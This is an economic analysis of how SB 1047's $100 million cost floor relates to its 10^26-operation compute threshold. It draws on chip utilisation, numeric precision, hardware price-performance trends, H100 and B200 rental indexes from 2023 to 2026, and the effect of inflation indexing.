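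Zhao and colleagues explain why this uses chips poorly. When a model trains on existing text, a chip processes many tokens together and uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations. When the model generates text, the chip has to fetch a large amount of stored data about the preceding text for every new token and does little arithmetic with it. Memory speed therefore limits the speed of generation, and the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

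DeepSeek-V3 provides little evidence about the size of this effect, because all its training after the main stage and the extension to longer texts took only 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours. Developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rely on reinforcement learning much more. If a fifth of 10^26 operations go into reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation and the rest run at 40 percent, all on H100s at 16 bits, the run takes 112 million chip-hours, compared with 70 million at 40 percent throughout. Reinforcement learning accounts for half of the 112 million. The 10 percent figure is only illustrative, but any similar gap in utilisation would make the same number of operations more expensive and so delay the crossing point.

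### Operations of different precision

SB 1047 ignored precision, so a 4-bit operation counted as much as a 16-bit one. Clark also treated operations at different precisions as equal when he divided 10^26 by an 8-bit speed for the H100 and a 16-bit speed for the A100. This keeps the compute threshold simple, and changing a model's precision doesn't move it across the threshold. Precision does affect the cost test, because that test converts operations into hours.

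At 40 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a 16-bit training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations on H100s takes 84 million chip-hours and costs $168 million, so the law covers the model. The same run in 8-bit takes 42 million chip-hours and costs $84 million, so the model is exempt. The two models could be almost equally capable. When DeepSeek trained two smaller models at both precisions, the 8-bit versions' prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit versions'.

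Using fewer bits therefore lowers the price of an operation even if rents do not change, and so does better software. Both gains are limited, because utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent and a 4-bit format leaves few bits to remove. They can bring the crossing forward by a year or two, but continuing to raise the effective cut-off for a decade would also require cheaper or faster chips.

In the table, "calculated" means a peak speed multiplied by an assumed utilisation. "Benchmark" means a short speed test scaled up to 10^26 operations, and "observed" means a complete training run scaled up the same way.

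| Chip | Precision | Utilisation | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16-bit | 60% | 148 million | Calculated (Clark) |
| H100 | 16-bit | 40% | 70 million | Calculated |
| H100 | 16-bit | 54% | 52 million | Benchmark (Patel and Nishball) |
| H100 | 16-bit | 35% | 81 million | Observed (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| H100 | 8-bit | 40% | 35 million | Calculated (Clark) |
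| H100 | 8-bit | 43% | 33 million | Benchmark (Patel and Nishball) |
| H800 | Mostly 8-bit | 17–20% | 72–85 million | Observed (DeepSeek-V3) |
| GB200 | 16-bit | 40% | 28 million | Calculated |
| GB200 | 8-bit | 40% | 14 million | Calculated |
| GB200 | 4-bit, with 16% of layers at 16-bit | 40% | 10 million | Calculated |
| GB300 | 4-bit, with 16% of layers at 16-bit | 40% | 8 million | Calculated |

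## What chip purchase prices show

Studies of hardware prices have found that a dollar buys roughly 30 to 50 percent more computing each year. At those rates, a run of 10^26 operations that costs $140 million today would cost $100 million in about a year. The estimates differ because the studies count different chips and measure speed in different ways. The studies also use chip purchase prices, while SB 1047 priced training runs at cloud rental prices.

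### The trend from 2006 to 2021

Most AI training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images on a screen. In 2022, the research institute Epoch AI combined two datasets to cover 470 GPUs, including gaming cards, that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It calculated price-performance by dividing each GPU's peak speed at 32-bit precision by its price. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent confidence interval: 2.24 to 2.72 years), which is an increase of about 33 percent a year.

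Researchers train models on only a few kinds of GPU, so Epoch AI also analyzed those separately. It identified 42 GPUs from 75 papers on milestone AI models and had prices for 26 of them. Their price-performance doubled every 2.07 years, which is growth of 40 percent a year. Because the sample was small, the confidence interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years, and the difference from the rate for the full list of GPUs was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suspected that AI laboratories had put more money into top chips over time, without the hardware itself improving any faster. Such a shift could still have lowered the price of compute under SB 1047, because the bill used an average market price and cloud companies buy the chips their customers want.

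Epoch AI considered it implausible that chip performance per dollar doubles in less than two years. The institute's later *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) implies a doubling time of 2.6 years. To compare leading data-centre chips, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, so each chip's price includes a share of the surrounding equipment.

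### What buyers paid from 2023 to 2025

A trend fitted through a list of models gives a chip that hardly sold as much weight as a bestseller. Epoch AI's newest estimate avoids this by weighting 24 chips by what buyers spent on them. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, it adds up the peak performance of all the chips sold and divides by the money paid for them:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

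The result grew by 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent, and doubled every 1.7 years. In nominal dollars, it grew by 45 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, still lists 49 percent as the current rate, although the data behind it end in 2025.

The gains came almost entirely in the second half of the period. Until mid-2024, most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and H200, and performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. According to the institute's quarterly figures, the GB200 and GB300 made up 20 percent of spending at the end of 2024 and 79 percent a year later. With the switch nearly complete, performance per dollar rose by only about 2 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

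The fitted rate is also higher than the growth from start to finish, because the fitted trend starts well below the actual figure for early 2023. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, which is about 40 percent a year after inflation, or 36 percent in nominal dollars. A nominal gain of 45 percent a year is therefore a reasonable estimate from these data, but a cautious estimate would be lower.

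A cost floor is set in nominal dollars, so finding the crossing point doesn't require choosing a price index, which is difficult. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* explains that its team debated at some length how to adjust a series like this for inflation. They chose consumer prices because no comprehensive index for AI goods exists.

### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

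*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 data-centre chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025, with launch prices for 68 of them. Speed at 16-bit precision rose by 62 percent a year and prices by 15 percent, so computing per dollar rose by 41 percent a year. At 32-bit precision, computing per dollar rose by 31 percent a year. The prices are nominal, so the 16-bit figure can be compared directly with Epoch AI's 45 percent.

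The researchers also give a 16-bit rate of 50 percent. That rate assumes that chips can skip zeros, as the H100's advertised speed does, so 41 percent is the better figure here.

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their estimate of progress is higher than the institute's older figure of 30 percent. The older figure was based on about 170 devices from many makers, so rarely used devices had more influence on the trend. It was also based on separate series for ordinary cores and tensor cores, the units for multiplying matrices that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two in one series, so their estimate includes the large jump in speed that tensor cores brought.

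Their series jumps a second time in 2016, when Nvidia's chips first had 16-bit hardware, because the researchers used the 32-bit speed for earlier chips. Anyone training a model benefited from both changes, but training already uses tensor cores and 16 or fewer bits, so neither can happen again. The researchers doubt that the trends will continue at these rates, and they expect diminishing returns from some recent sources of speed, such as lower precision and joining several pieces of silicon into one chip.

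In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted their own trend to the institute's hardware database and found that the price of a unit of 16-bit speed falls by 30 percent a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 43 percent more each year (1/0.7 = 1.43), compared with 30 percent more in the older estimate. If a training run costs $200 million now, its cost would fall to $100 million in 1.9 years at the 43 percent rate, but mistaking the price drop for a 30 percent gain per dollar would put that date 2.6 years away.

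### Crossing times

The table applies the earlier crossing formula to a fixed $100 million floor. Its entries are calculations that assume steady growth. The 45 percent column uses the nominal rate from the spending-weighted estimate. The 30 percent column is close to the older estimates and to the low end of the newer interval, which is about 32 percent in nominal dollars if inflation affects both ends equally.

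The starting costs come from H100 runs. At $2 per chip-hour, the roughly 52 million chip-hours in Patel and Nishball's 16-bit benchmark cost $105 million, and the 70 million chip-hours of a 16-bit run at 40 percent utilisation cost $140 million. At about $2.50 per chip-hour, the 81 million chip-hours implied by Meta's Llama run cost $200 million.

| Cost of 10^26 operations today | Crossing point at 30% a year | Crossing point at 45% a year | Effective cut-off after five years at 30% | Effective cut-off after five years at 45% |
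|---|---|---|---|---|
| $105 million | 0.2 years | 0.1 years | 3.5 × 10^26 | 6.1 × 10^26 |
| $140 million | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 2.7 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| $200 million | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 1.9 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

Raising the starting cost from $105 million to $200 million delays the crossing by about two years, while changing the growth rate from 30 to 45 percent moves it by nine months at most. An estimate of the date therefore depends first on how many chip-hours a run needs and what each one costs. The growth rate matters more later on, and after five years the faster rate gives a cut-off about 70 percent higher than the slower one, whatever the starting cost.

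The full interval of the spending-weighted estimate is wider than the range in the table, running from about 32 to 62 percent a year in nominal dollars. At those rates, the cost of a $200 million training run would fall to $100 million in 1.4 to 2.5 years. Even this wider range is a weak guide to the next few years, because the estimate covers only 12 quarters and one large change of chip generation.

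### Peak speed and training speed

All these studies use the peak speeds that manufacturers publish. A new chip lowers the cost of a training run only if developers can use its extra speed, and the GB200's early faults showed that this can take many months after the chip goes on sale. If developers switch to a chip with twice the peak speed per dollar but utilisation falls from 40 to 30 percent, each dollar buys only 1.5 times as many useful operations as before.

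Epoch AI's measure also treats precision differently from the bill. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 scores the same at both. Under SB 1047, switching from 16 to 8 bits could therefore have cut the cost of a run without any improvement in this measure. When Zheng and colleagues included such savings by measuring each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, the price per unit of speed fell by 41 percent a year, so a dollar bought about 69 percent more each year. That rate is too high for a lasting trend in training, because developers cannot keep halving the number of bits.

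Low precision still somewhat affects the spending-weighted estimate. In Epoch AI's table, the GB300 has 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the GB200 has 1.76 times. Much of the GB300's lead over the GB200 probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300, a chip of the same generation as the GB300, is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while halving the bits usually only doubles the speed. A developer who trains at 8 or 16 bits gets none of this extra speed. If the GB300 only matched the GB200's performance per dollar, the average for the end of 2025 would be about 13 percent lower.

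Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Over the same 18 years, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory) per dollar grew by only about 8 percent a year. In reinforcement learning, memory speed limits how quickly a model can generate answers. If it limited a whole training run, a cost of $140 million would take about four and a half years to fall to $100 million, compared with less than a year at a 45 percent annual rate of improvement. Memory limits some parts of real runs and arithmetic limits others, so more reinforcement learning would slow the fall in their cost.

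But peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index measures total capacity for running finished models, not the cost of training, but generating text for reinforcement learning is similar work. The latest chips may therefore generate that text more efficiently than the long-run memory trend suggests.

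### Jumps between generations

The growth of 45 percent a year in computing per dollar is an average of long flat periods and short steep ones, so the date when a training run's cost falls to $100 million depends on when the next generation of chips arrives. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $140 million. If computing per dollar doubles each year, as it did during the switch to Blackwell chips, the cost reaches $100 million in about six months. If 18 months of 6 percent growth come first, it takes almost two years.

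Higher prices can also offset much of a new chip generation's gain in speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* reports Morgan Stanley estimates that large cloud companies will pay about $7.8 million for a rack of 72 GPUs from Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. At those prices, a Rubin rack must be almost twice as fast as a GB300 rack to match its computing per dollar of hardware.

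The GPUs, at an estimated $55,000 each, account for only about half the price of the Rubin rack. Memory, including storage drives, makes up about a quarter. Epoch AI's newest estimate uses the price of the chip or module alone, so it would leave out any increase in the cost of the other equipment. The older method, which divided the price of a whole server among its chips, would include it.

### From purchase price to cloud price

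A chip's purchase price accounts for only part of its rent. The newest estimate of the H100's price in 2025 is $26,000, or 74 cents an hour over four years of continuous use. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the other $1.26 covers the rest of the server, the network, the building, electricity, idle hours, interest and profit. If the chip's price halved and nothing else changed, the rent would fall by only 19 percent, to $1.63. Electricity is a small part of the total. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that energy makes up 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing such models, compared with 47 to 65 percent for hardware.

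Google and Amazon design their own chips and did not sell them to outside customers during the period, so Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners as the price. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. Customers who rent a TPU v6e also pay Google's margin, which this figure leaves out. Most spending goes to Nvidia, so excluding the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 would lower the overall average for the end of 2025 by only about 6 percent.

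A cloud average can also include old chips, while the spending-weighted estimate counts only new purchases. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, buyers spent about $137 billion on the GB200 and GB300 and about $125 billion on the H100 and H200. Most of the H100s and H200s were probably still in use. The price of a new H100 fell only from $30,000 to $26,000 in two years, or about 7 percent a year. Nearly all the improvement in computing per dollar came from switching to newer chips. Owners of older chips have to cut their rents to compete only if there are enough newer chips to meet demand, and in 2026 demand was strong enough for rents to rise.

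## What cloud rental prices show

Chips have improved steadily, but cloud rents have not fallen steadily. The rent for an H100 fell for about two years, reached a low in autumn 2025 and rose through 2026. At the one-year contract rent of October 2025, a competently executed H100 run of 10^26 operations cost between $68 million and $136 million, depending on how efficiently the developer used the chips. At the rents customers paid smaller cloud companies a year later, the same run cost between $110 million and $219 million. The $100 million threshold could therefore have exempted such a run in 2025 but not in late 2026.

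### Break-even rents

The break-even rent is the hourly price per chip at which 10^26 operations cost $100 million. It equals $100 million divided by the number of chip-hours needed for those operations. If the market rent is lower, the $100 million threshold exempts some models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Chip and type of run | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Break-even rent |
|---|---|---|
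| H100, 16-bit, at the overall speed of Meta's Llama run | 81 million | $1.23 |
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 70 million | $1.42 |
| H100, 16-bit, 54% utilisation (benchmark) | 52 million | $1.92 |
| H100, 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 35 million | $2.85 |
| B200, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 31 million | $3.24 |
| B200, 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 15 million | $6.48 |

Nvidia rates the B200, a Blackwell chip, at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a little below the GB200 and 2.3 times the H100. Its 40 percent utilisation is an assumption carried over from the H100.

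The H100 rows assume the SXM version used in large clusters, which sits on a special server board. Nvidia also sells the H100 as an ordinary expansion card, with a 16-bit peak of about 756 trillion operations per second instead of 989 trillion. At 40 percent utilisation, the card's break-even rent is only $1.09. Some price lists put both versions under one name.

### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

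A customer can rent a chip on demand, which means by the hour and without commitment, or sign a contract for months or years at a lower price. The sellers are hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) and neoclouds (smaller firms that specialise in AI chips).

Reports of the H100's peak rental price vary. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* puts it at around $8 an hour in early 2024. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis publishes a broad average of market prices, and its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists $6.62 for the second half of 2023, the earliest period covered, and $5.78 for the first quarter of 2024. The $8 figure was therefore probably what the more expensive providers charged. Customers who signed one-year contracts in late 2023 paid much less, mostly between $2.65 and $3.30 an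 hour.

The one-year contract price then fell until October 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the low at $1.70 and reports a rise of almost 40 percent, to $2.35, by March 2026. Both prices are midpoints of the ranges in the firm's price history, so using midpoints for the other dates keeps the series consistent.

By this measure, the H100 cost as much to rent in March 2026 as in the second quarter of 2024, when the drafters of SB 1047 added the $100 million floor. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations cost $165 million on both dates. The cost dipped to $119 million in between but stayed above $100 million. Even the cheaper contracts of late 2025, at $1.45 an hour, were 3 cents above the rent at which 10^26 operations would cost $100 million.

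At the benchmark utilisation of 54 percent, the cost of a more efficient 16-bit run would have fallen below $100 million in July 2025, stayed there through January 2026 and risen to about $108 million in February. An 8-bit run at 40 percent utilisation would already have cost slightly less than $100 million in the first quarter of 2024, before the $100 million floor was added to the bill. Its cost would have fallen to $60 million in October 2025 and risen to $82 million by March 2026.

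SemiAnalysis' broad average moved differently, falling from $6.62 to $2.84 by October 2025. It was still $2.80 in March 2026, although contract prices had risen by more than a third. At that average, the cost of an 8-bit run crossed the $100 million threshold twice within four months, rising from $98 million in July 2025 to $102 million in August and September, then falling to just under $100 million in October.

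Every reading for autumn 2026 is higher than the March contract price, though none comes from the same series as that price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.92 on demand and $3.26 for reserved chips in early November. The latest figure is an "implied" rent of $2.95 on 28 November, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes is a small outlet and did not name the indexes, so its two figures are weaker evidence than Sarı's.

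### Why rents rose while chips improved

Better chips make compute cheaper to supply, but a cloud company with no idle machines has little reason to pass that saving on to customers. Until late 2025, many providers had idle machines and competed to rent them out before newer chips arrived. Most people in the market expected H100 rental prices to drop sharply once Blackwell chips were widely available.

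Instead, demand grew faster than supply. SemiAnalysis attributes most of the growth to inference (running finished models for users). Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code work through long tasks, often many at once, and image and video generators also became popular. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter.

Supply was also slow to respond. Contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach about four and five times their level of a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026. AI companies also renewed the leases on their old H100s, which kept those chips off the market.

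Under SB 1047, a surge in the use of finished models would therefore have raised the official cost of training a new one. The H200 shows how large this effect can be. It has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, which helps most with inference. On 28 November, the H200's implied rent was $6.88, more than twice the H100's. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations would have cost $483 million on H200s and $207 million on H100s.

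SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps to arrange rentals, so it benefits when people believe compute is scarce. Other figures also show rents rising, though some come from interested parties too. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in late October that H100 rents had risen by 35 percent since January and B200 rents by 120 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Those figures come from Ornn, a start-up that publishes rental indexes and also brokers chips. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm led Ornn's seed round.

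How long the shortage will last is uncertain. SemiAnalysis expected further increases in spring 2026 but said new GB300 clusters could ease the pressure. Two investors told Newcomer they had turned down deals in compute trading, partly because the shortage might be temporary. If supply catches up, H100 rents could fall quickly.

### B200 rents

In early March 2026, renting a B200 cost about as much per hour as renting an H100. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) reported that the B200's hourly price on Ornn's index then rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation, this raised the cost of 10^26 operations from $71 million to $153 million.

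The B200 probably started above its break-even rent of $3.24 as well. Tunguz put the gap between B200 and H200 rents at $1.80 in April 2026, close to the gap when the B200 reached the rental market in September 2025. With that gap, the B200 could have started below $3.24 only if the H200 had rented for less than about $1.44, and even the older H100 cost $2 to $3 on demand that month. The market cost of a 16-bit run on B200s therefore seems to have fallen below $100 million over the winter and risen back above it in spring.

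Whether SB 1047 covered a B200 run slightly above the compute threshold would have depended on when the run started. A 16-bit run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations would have cost $93 million in early March, which would have exempted the model, and $199 million six weeks later.

Tunguz noticed that B200 rents tended to jump around the release of major AI models, which he took as evidence of demand shocks. But AI companies released major models so often in this period that many jumps would have fallen near a release by chance. The size of the spring surge is also in doubt. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to the indexes of the data company Silicon Data, puts the B200's rise in March at 24 percent, far less than the rise in Ornn's index over the six weeks from early March.

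By November, B200 rents were above break-even for 8-bit runs too. Sarı's median on-demand price was $7.99, which put the cost of an 8-bit run at $123 million. The implied rent on 28 November was $9.52, which put it at $147 million.

The table converts the main rental prices into the cost of 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilisation. The prices come from different kinds of index, so small differences between rows mean little.

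| Date | Chip and price | Hourly rent | Cost at 16 bits | Cost at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | H100, broad average (SemiAnalysis) | $6.62 | $465 million | $232 million |
| Second half of 2023 | H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $2.98 | $209 million | $104 million |
| Second quarter of 2024 | H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $165 million | $82 million |
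| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $119 million | $60 million |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $165 million | $82 million |
| Early March 2026 | B200, Ornn's index (Tunguz) | $2.31 | $71 million | $36 million |
| Late April 2026 | B200, Ornn's index (Tunguz) | $4.95 | $153 million | $76 million |
| 16 October 2026 | H100, completed rentals (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $192 million | $96 million |
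| November 2026 | H100, advertised on demand (Sarı) | $3.92 | $275 million | $138 million |
| November 2026 | B200, advertised on demand (Sarı) | $7.99 | $247 million | $123 million |
| 28 November 2026 | H100, implied rent (EconoTimes) | $2.95 | $207 million | $104 million |
| 28 November 2026 | B200, implied rent (EconoTimes) | $9.52 | $294 million | $147 million |

In early March 2026, the $100 million floor would have raised the effective cut-off for an 8-bit training run on B200s to 2.8 × 10^26 operations. At any of the November rents, the cut-off was back at 10^26.

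The November figures also show that a newer chip is not always cheaper per operation. A B200 does 2.3 times as much arithmetic per hour as an H100, so training on it is cheaper only if its rent is less than 2.3 times as high. At Sarı's median prices, the B200's rent was about twice the H100's, which made it slightly cheaper per operation. At the implied rents of 28 November, the B200's rent was 3.2 times the H100's, so training on the older H100 would have cost 30 percent less.

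### How the indexes are built

The indexes a developer could have used for SB 1047's "average market prices" collect different prices and average them differently.

| Index | Prices used | Averaging method | Hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | Monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers | Range covering the middle half of prices | Mostly a neocloud market |
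| SemiAnalysis, composite | Market prices collected hourly, plus the contract survey | Weighted mean | Included, with extra weight |
| CF Benchmarks (draft) | On-demand quotes | Mean of all quotes, with a cap for each provider | Excluded |
| Sarı | Advertised prices | Median of the providers' medians | Included |

The contract survey is the closest to what large customers pay. Most rentals run for at least six months, according to SemiAnalysis, at privately negotiated prices. Advertised prices often change only after contract prices do, which probably partly explains why the firm's composite stayed flat while contract prices rose. The composite also gives more weight to hyperscalers and blends in new survey results gradually.

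CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft the company had not yet approved, takes the mean of all on-demand quotes, so a provider with more listings counts for more, up to a quarter of the total. It also removes a provider whose average price moves by more than 33 percent between consecutive accepted readings, until that price is within 30 percent of the others' median. This rule keeps out typing errors, but in a shortage it would also exclude the first company to raise its price by 40 percent until the others began to catch up.

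Sarı counts each provider once, so a provider with a few hundred chips influences the median as much as Microsoft does. His figures leave out negotiated contracts and combine the SXM and card versions of the H100.

Ornn and its partner, the exchange operator Intercontinental Exchange, say that Ornn's index uses only completed transactions (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). That excludes advertised prices that nobody pays, but such an index can swing when few customers trade. In May 2026, Ornn's H100 index jumped to about $3.20 and fell back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose steadily to $2.64, according to the unofficial guide. At 8 bits, a run that started during the jump would have cost $112 million by Ornn's index but would have stayed below $93 million by Silicon Data's.

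### How far the average can move on one day

On 26 April 2026, CCIR's *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026) listed hourly H100 rents of $6.52, $3.59 and $2.69 for three grades of service, which differ in features such as the network between the chips and the type of server. At those rents, an 8-bit run of 10^26 operations would have cost $229 million, $126 million or $94 million, so the choice of grade alone could have taken it below the $100 million threshold. CCIR is a little-known publisher, but the EconoTimes figures from mid-October show a similar split, with the same run costing $96 million at the price of completed rentals and $124 million at the median advertised price.

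Individual offers differ even more. On 5 November, Sarı found H200s on demand for $2.09 an hour at Beam and $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations would cost $147 million at Beam's price and $967 million at Azure's. Providers also sell spot capacity, which they can take back at short notice. Sarı puts the usual spot discount for chips of the H100's generation at 46 percent, so an average that included spot prices would be well below his on-demand median.

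An average over several chips also depends on how the chips are weighted. Suppose that in early March 2026 the market consisted of H100s at the one-year contract price and B200s at Ornn's price. If each chip type performed half of the 10^26 operations at 16 bits, the run would have cost $118 million. If customers rented the two types for equal numbers of hours, the run would have cost $99.9 million at the average price per operation. The second average gives B200s more weight because they perform more operations per hour. Both are reasonable readings of "average market prices", but only the first puts the run above the $100 million floor.

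The choice of index matters more when rents are low. At SemiAnalysis' contract price for October 2025, an 8-bit training run would have cost $100 million at 1.7 × 10^26 operations. At the firm's composite price for that month, it would have cost that much at almost exactly 10^26. A developer training a model between those two sizes could have defended either answer on whether the run cost more than $100 million. In mid-October 2026, the cut-off was 1.04 × 10^26 operations at the price of completed rentals and 10^26 at the median advertised price, so the choice would have affected only models within 4 percent of the compute threshold.

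### Prices for a run of this size

Many of the published prices are for quantities far too small for a frontier training run. An 8-bit run of 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilisation would need about 14,600 H100s for 100 days. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers it asked had none left. Its price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. In November, Sarı could confirm that chips were available for only 30 percent of H100 listings and 15 percent of B200 listings. An average of such listings includes some prices at which nobody could rent.

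AI companies usually get capacity on this scale through four- or five-year contracts for clusters that can contain tens of thousands of chips. The prices in those contracts are mostly private, and they reflect the market at signing, which may be years before a training run starts. Because SB 1047 used the market price at the start of training, a company that began a run in 2026 under an old, cheap contract would have had an official cost higher than what it paid.

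The bill did not limit the average to American prices either. In October 2026, a provider in eastern China offered H100s on a five-year contract for about 14.58 yuan (roughly $2) an hour, though no customer had yet signed, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. An 8-bit run would have cost about $70 million at that price.

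A widely accepted reference price would settle some of these questions. In August 2026, CME Group (2026), which runs the largest American futures exchanges, announced futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 rental indexes. Silicon Data's chief executive said in the announcement that two companies buying the same capacity "could pay wildly different prices" without knowing who had the better deal. Futures would also give developers a market estimate of rent for a later start date, which they could use to predict whether the threshold would cover a planned run.

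Campbell reports in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME Group had hoped to start trading compute futures in early October but did not get regulatory approval in time. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American futures regulator, has asked for public comment on the contracts. According to Newcomer, the main open question is whether compute is standardised and interchangeable enough for such a market. If the regulator approves the contracts, each will follow the hourly rent of a single chip. A legislature using them would still have to choose the chip, the precision and the utilisation to convert that rent into the cost of 10^26 operations.

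## What consumer price indexes show about indexing

SB 1047's yearly adjustment for inflation would have raised the cost threshold to $103,087,300 in January 2026 and to about $106.7 million in January 2027. These increases of 3 to 4 percent a year are small compared with the swings in cloud rental prices.

### Opposite effects of inflation and indexing

General inflation makes $100 million worth less, so by itself it brings more models under a law with a fixed dollar threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $80 million, a $100 million threshold corresponds to 1.25 × 10^26 operations. If all prices, including the price of compute, then rise by 3 percent a year, 10^26 operations will cost $92.7 million after five years, and the threshold will correspond to only 1.08 × 10^26 operations.

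Indexing cancels that effect. In the same example, the floor rises to $115.9 million and the cut-off stays at 1.25 × 10^26. Inflation also makes an unindexed revenue test cover more companies, because sales tend to rise with prices while the test's dollar figure stays the same.

Over the long run, compute has become cheaper while most other things have become more expensive. Inflation therefore slightly slows the growth of the exemption if the floor is fixed. Indexing the floor makes the exemption grow faster, because the floor rises while the cost of compute falls. thezvi complained that the bill now weakened over time, and he quoted the indexing clause but blamed cheaper compute and more efficient algorithms. The arithmetic supports his emphasis on compute.

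### The combined rate

Let g again be the yearly gain in price-performance in nominal dollars, and let i be the inflation rate. A fixed floor buys 1 + g times as much compute each year. An indexed floor also contains 1 + i times as many dollars, so the compute it buys grows by:

(1 + g) × (1 + i) − 1

Economists calculate the real gain in price-performance the same way. The compute an indexed floor buys therefore grows at the real rate, while the compute a fixed floor buys grows at the nominal rate.

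With a nominal gain of 45 percent and inflation of 3 percent, the indexed rate is 1.45 × 1.03 − 1, or about 49 percent. Epoch AI also found rates of 45 and 49 percent when it weighted chips by what buyers spent on them. The match is only approximate for SB 1047, because Epoch AI adjusted for inflation with the national index rather than California's. In 2025, California's index rose 3.1 percent and the national one 2.6 percent, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Consumer Price Index* (2026).

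After five years, a fixed floor buys 6.4 times as much compute as at the start, and an indexed floor buys about 7.3 times as much (7.4 times without rounding the rate to 49 percent). In the earlier example, where 10^26 operations cost $200 million today, that cost falls to the indexed floor about seven weeks sooner than to the fixed one. After five years, the indexed floor buys 3.7 × 10^26 operations, compared with 3.2 × 10^26 for the fixed floor.

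California's consumer price index rose by 41 percent between 2015 and 2025, so indexing would have raised the threshold by 41 percent over those ten years. At a growth rate of 45 percent a year, the compute a dollar buys increases by more than that in one year.

Indexing matters more when chips improve slowly. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year after inflation, or about 3 percent in nominal dollars. Indexing would have accounted for about half of the growth in the amount of compute an indexed threshold could buy.

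High inflation also widens the gap between a fixed threshold and an indexed one. California's annual consumer price index rose by 7.3 percent in 2022. If inflation stayed at that rate and compute per inflation-adjusted dollar kept growing by 49 percent a year, the amount of compute a fixed threshold buys would grow by about 39 percent a year, compared with 49 percent for an indexed threshold.

### Counting inflation once

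Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's GB200 show how easily inflation can be counted twice. In its table, the chip's performance per dollar rises by about 2 percent between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. The whole gain comes from converting older prices into 2025 dollars, because Epoch AI assumes the same purchase price throughout and the chip did not get faster. At that price, a fixed $100 million would have bought the same number of GB200s at the end of the year as at the start.

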